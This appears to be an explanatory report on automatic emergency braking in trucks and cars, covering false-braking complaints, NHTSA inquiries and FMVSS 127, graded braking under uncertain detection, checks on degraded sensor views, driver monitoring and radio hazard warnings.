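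The agencies later decided to revise the proposal and planned to publish the new version in July 2026, according to Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging are on DOT’s to-do*. Land Line reported that the new version had not appeared by November.

Manufacturers already sell AEB on trucks without a mandate. The New Atlas article *Daimler's newest active safety tech helps big rigs avoid big crashes* describes an updated radar-and-camera system for the 2027 Freightliner Cascadia, which avoided dummy vehicles in demonstrations at Daimler's proving ground. Such demonstrations show what the system can do, but not how often it brakes unnecessarily.

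Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is harder to design for a truck than for a car. A loaded truck needs more room to stop from 60 mph, so its software has to start braking more than a second earlier, when the object looks smaller and the detection is less certain.

### The cost of braking for nothing

Needless braking can cause rear-end collisions, and on a slippery road it can also make an articulated truck jackknife, meaning the tractor loses grip and the trailer pushes it around. In Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, a driver describes jackknifing on a snowy Michigan highway and nearly hitting the median after the truck's emergency brakes activated falsely. This is a single account, and Land Line belongs to a truckers' association that opposes the mandate.

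Adler reports in *NHTSA probes Freightliner Cascadia automatic emergency braking* that NHTSA opened an inquiry in 2023 into about 250,000 Freightliner Cascadias after 18 complaints of emergency braking with no obstacle. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. In NHTSA's own test, a Cascadia braked hard for a steel plate on the road. Daimler objected that the test did not represent real driving. But road crews do cover trenches with such plates, and FMVSS 127 includes the same kind of test for cars.

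According to Land Line, NHTSA has since reviewed hundreds of reports about Freightliner and Western Star trucks. Of these, 24 involve a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. The inquiry is still open, and the reports don't establish that false braking caused those crashes.

A larger set of complaints about Tesla cars involves milder braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed an inquiry into 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars after about 25,900 reports from all sources, none involving a crash or injury. The braking did not involve AEB. It happened at highway speed while a driver-assistance function was on, and typically slowed the cars by 10 to 20 mph without stopping them or causing them to leave their lane.

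Nobody has shown what caused the rise in complaints. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* notes that complaints increased when Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, which could mean that relying only on cameras produced more false detections. But they also increased after Tesla announced a recall for false braking that year, and the publicity may have prompted more drivers to report the problem. Complaints fell after software updates, from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025.

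If the reports are complete, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a crash is about one in 8,600 per reported event. That suggests brief, moderate braking rarely causes a crash, but it offers little evidence about the risk when a truck brakes to a halt.

Stopping on a highway puts a vehicle in much greater danger. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes two crashes in October 2025 in which another vehicle hit a Tesla that had stopped on a freeway. The news site Electrek matched the crashes to redacted reports that suggest driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of impact. The reports don't show why the cars stopped, so false braking is only one possible explanation.

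Carmakers warn that FMVSS 127 will make needless braking more common, because a car that must avoid contact at high speed has to brake earlier and on weaker evidence. NHTSA called this speculative, said there was too little data to estimate how often false braking happens, and assumed the rule would not change the rate. That assumption is weak, because lowering a confidence threshold produces more false detections unless the detector also improves. But NHTSA put the rule's benefits at 17 to 21 times its costs, so extra rear-end crashes would have to cancel more than 90% of the benefits before the costs outweighed them.

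Drivers may also switch off a system that brakes too often. A system that would prevent 60% of rear-end crashes if always left on would prevent 57% if 5% of drivers turned it off. A more sensitive one that would prevent 70% would prevent only about 53% if 25% of drivers turned it off. FMVSS 127 deals with this by banning off switches in most cases and requiring AEB to come back on each time the car starts. The NTSB criticised Ford for letting drivers disable AEB, although it was on in the San Antonio car.

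### Responding to doubt in steps

A system can respond to a weak detection with a mild action, short of full braking, that has little downside if the detection is false. It can then respond more strongly as the evidence improves.

Suppose a truck at 60 mph gets the first faint sign of a stopped car at 150 m but cannot confirm it until 70 m. It can brake lightly in the meantime, with a half-second delay before each change in braking:

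| Braking before confirmation | Speed at 70 m | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 mph | Hits at 31 mph |
| 1 m/s² | 54 mph | Hits at 9 mph |
| 2 m/s² | 48 mph | Stops in time |

If nothing is there, the truck has slowed to 48 mph unnecessarily, but the drivers behind have had nearly three seconds to adjust. The false-activation tests in FMVSS 127 permit unneeded braking of just under 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²), so a car that braked this lightly would pass. A system that slows down too often would still hold up traffic and tempt drivers to overtake.

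The truck can also change lanes if it detects the object early and the next lane is clear. This avoids the object even if the system can't tell whether it is a bag or a concrete block. The truck needs about 88 m to change lanes safely at 60 mph, so detecting the object at 70 m is too late.

A driver-assistance system can also warn the driver before its confidence is high enough to brake, as Ford's does, but drivers may start to ignore warnings if most are false.

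A driverless vehicle that can no longer drive safely has to stop. Stopping in the lane is quick but leaves an obstacle in fast traffic, while reaching the shoulder or an exit takes longer and requires sensors that still work. A truck can prepare by constantly updating a short stopping path based on the last stretch of road its sensors detected clearly.

### Recognising a degraded view

These responses depend on an accurate estimate of how far the system can currently detect objects. An empty object list can mean an empty road or a blinded sensor, so the system needs other evidence to distinguish the two.

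Software can check each sensor directly. A camera image with low contrast or large areas of pure white suggests fog or glare, and a sudden drop in the number of lidar returns suggests dirt or spray. The software can also compare sensors. If radar tracks a vehicle for several seconds and the camera software detects nothing, one of them is probably wrong. A camera-only system can't make this comparison.

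Mapped road signs provide another test of visibility. If the camera software usually recognises such signs from 200 m away, a later detection suggests poor visibility. The software can also record how far away it first confirms other vehicles. If that distance falls from 180 m to 80 m on a wet road, the truck should slow to about 49 mph. This second check works poorly on a quiet road at night, when there may be no other vehicles for several minutes.

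Sensors that detect large, bright objects well can still miss dark ones. A truck that recognises every reflective sign at 200 m might not detect an unlit motorcycle until 60 m, so checks based on signs can make the system overestimate its detection range for darker objects.

FMVSS 127 requires AEB to monitor itself for faults, including blocked sensors, and to warn the driver when it can no longer meet the standard. The November 2026 proposal would add procedures to verify this, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. But the braking tests exclude rain, fog and a low sun ahead, so they don't measure how well a car performs in the conditions in the Tesla inquiry. In that inquiry, NHTSA is also examining which cars can use Tesla's updated visibility check.

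A driverless truck has to slow down or stop on its own when its view deteriorates, because nobody is aboard to respond to a warning light.

### The human backup and what replaces it

A driver gets little practice at correcting a system that rarely fails. Suppose a car meets a stopped vehicle in its lane once per 1,000 hours and handles 99% of these cases. Someone who drives 300 hours a year would need to step in about once in 330 years. That driver would reasonably expect the car to respond, and at highway speed would have only seconds to react if it didn't.

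Driver monitoring is meant to keep the driver's attention on the road, usually with a camera that tracks the eyes. Ford's system restarted its count of time spent looking away whenever the driver briefly glanced ahead, and NTSB investigators concluded that such systems need to evaluate glances over a longer period. They called for US performance requirements and noted that the European safety-rating program and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety already use stricter tests.

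In the San Antonio crash, tracking the driver's glances over a longer period could have given him enough room to stop. He looked away for at least 14 of the last 30 seconds before impact, including 4 of the last 5. A system that issued an alert once a driver had looked away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30 would have alerted him at least 5 seconds before impact, when the Honda was about 167 m away. If he had taken 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 8 m/s², he would have needed about 120 m to stop.

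But Ford's system had already alerted him eight seconds before the crash, and he went back to looking at the screen. The system therefore needs to do more than alert the driver, such as slowing the car if he keeps looking away. Monitoring also can't establish whether a driver who is looking at the road is paying attention to it. A longer count would not have helped in Philadelphia, where the camera recorded the driver as looking at the windshield.

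In a driverless truck, the separate braking channel, the checks on visibility and the ability to stop safely have to replace the driver. Remote staff can help a stopped truck or suggest a route around a closed lane, but they are poorly suited to emergency braking. If video delay and reaction time add up to two seconds, a truck at 60 mph travels 54 m before the brakes respond. The connection may also fail.

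A federal proposal from June 2026 takes the same approach for light vehicles without manual controls. On-board systems would have to control the brakes, so a system that could only receive braking commands from outside would not qualify, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*. The test would measure stopping distance from the moment the automated system sends the braking command, so like the truck brake standard, it would leave out the time the system takes to detect an object.

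### Hazard warnings from outside the vehicle

Other vehicles and roadside equipment can warn a vehicle by radio about hazards its own sensors can't yet detect, such as a stopped car beyond a hill. Deciding how far to trust these warnings is difficult because they may arrive late, give the wrong position or describe something that is no longer there.

Hasan and colleagues propose using such warnings only to prepare the vehicle. A report of a hazard puts it in a "cautious state", in which it slows gently and avoids unnecessary lane changes. Only its own sensors can trigger emergency braking. The vehicle has to begin slowing when its distance from the hazard is its detection distance plus

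(v² − v_c²) / (2a)

where v is its normal speed, v_c is the cautious speed and a is the gentle braking rate. For example, a truck with a detection distance of 60 m has to slow from 60 to 48 mph to be able to stop on a dry road. At 1 m/s² that takes about 129 m, so the warning has to arrive at least 189 m before the hazard.

Hasan and colleagues conclude that a vehicle receiving warnings is always at least as safe as one without them, even if a warning is wrong or missing. If no warning comes, the vehicle drives as it would have anyway. If the hazard is closer than reported, the vehicle has at least begun to slow. If the hazard is farther away than reported, the vehicle returns to normal driving too early, and if the hazard doesn't exist, the vehicle slows unnecessarily. In their simulation of a stationary hazard on a highway, the warnings gave the vehicle more time and allowed gentler braking.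 Without them, it had about 3.1 seconds left when it detected the hazard and needed to brake at 3.3 m/s².

The safety argument depends on the vehicle's own sensors detecting every real hazard within their range. A warning would be most valuable when the truck's perception system misses a hazard. But if the truck receives a correct warning about a stopped car and then fails to detect it, the rules treat the warning as false and the truck speeds up again.

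A safer rule would keep the truck slow until it had passed the reported position. Driving 400 m at 48 mph instead of 60 adds less than four seconds, but the delays from frequent false warnings would add up, and each slowdown would expose the truck to faster traffic behind it. Hasan and colleagues also assume that messages come from trusted sources, so a real system would need protection against forged messages.

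Somebody also has to report the hazard first. The stopped cars in Philadelphia were from 2006 and 2012, probably too old to have equipment to send a warning. The driver who swerved around them did so only seconds before the Ford arrived. In 2024 NHTSA denied a petition from the company Autotalks to include this kind of communication in FMVSS 127, so the standard leaves detection to the vehicle's own sensors.
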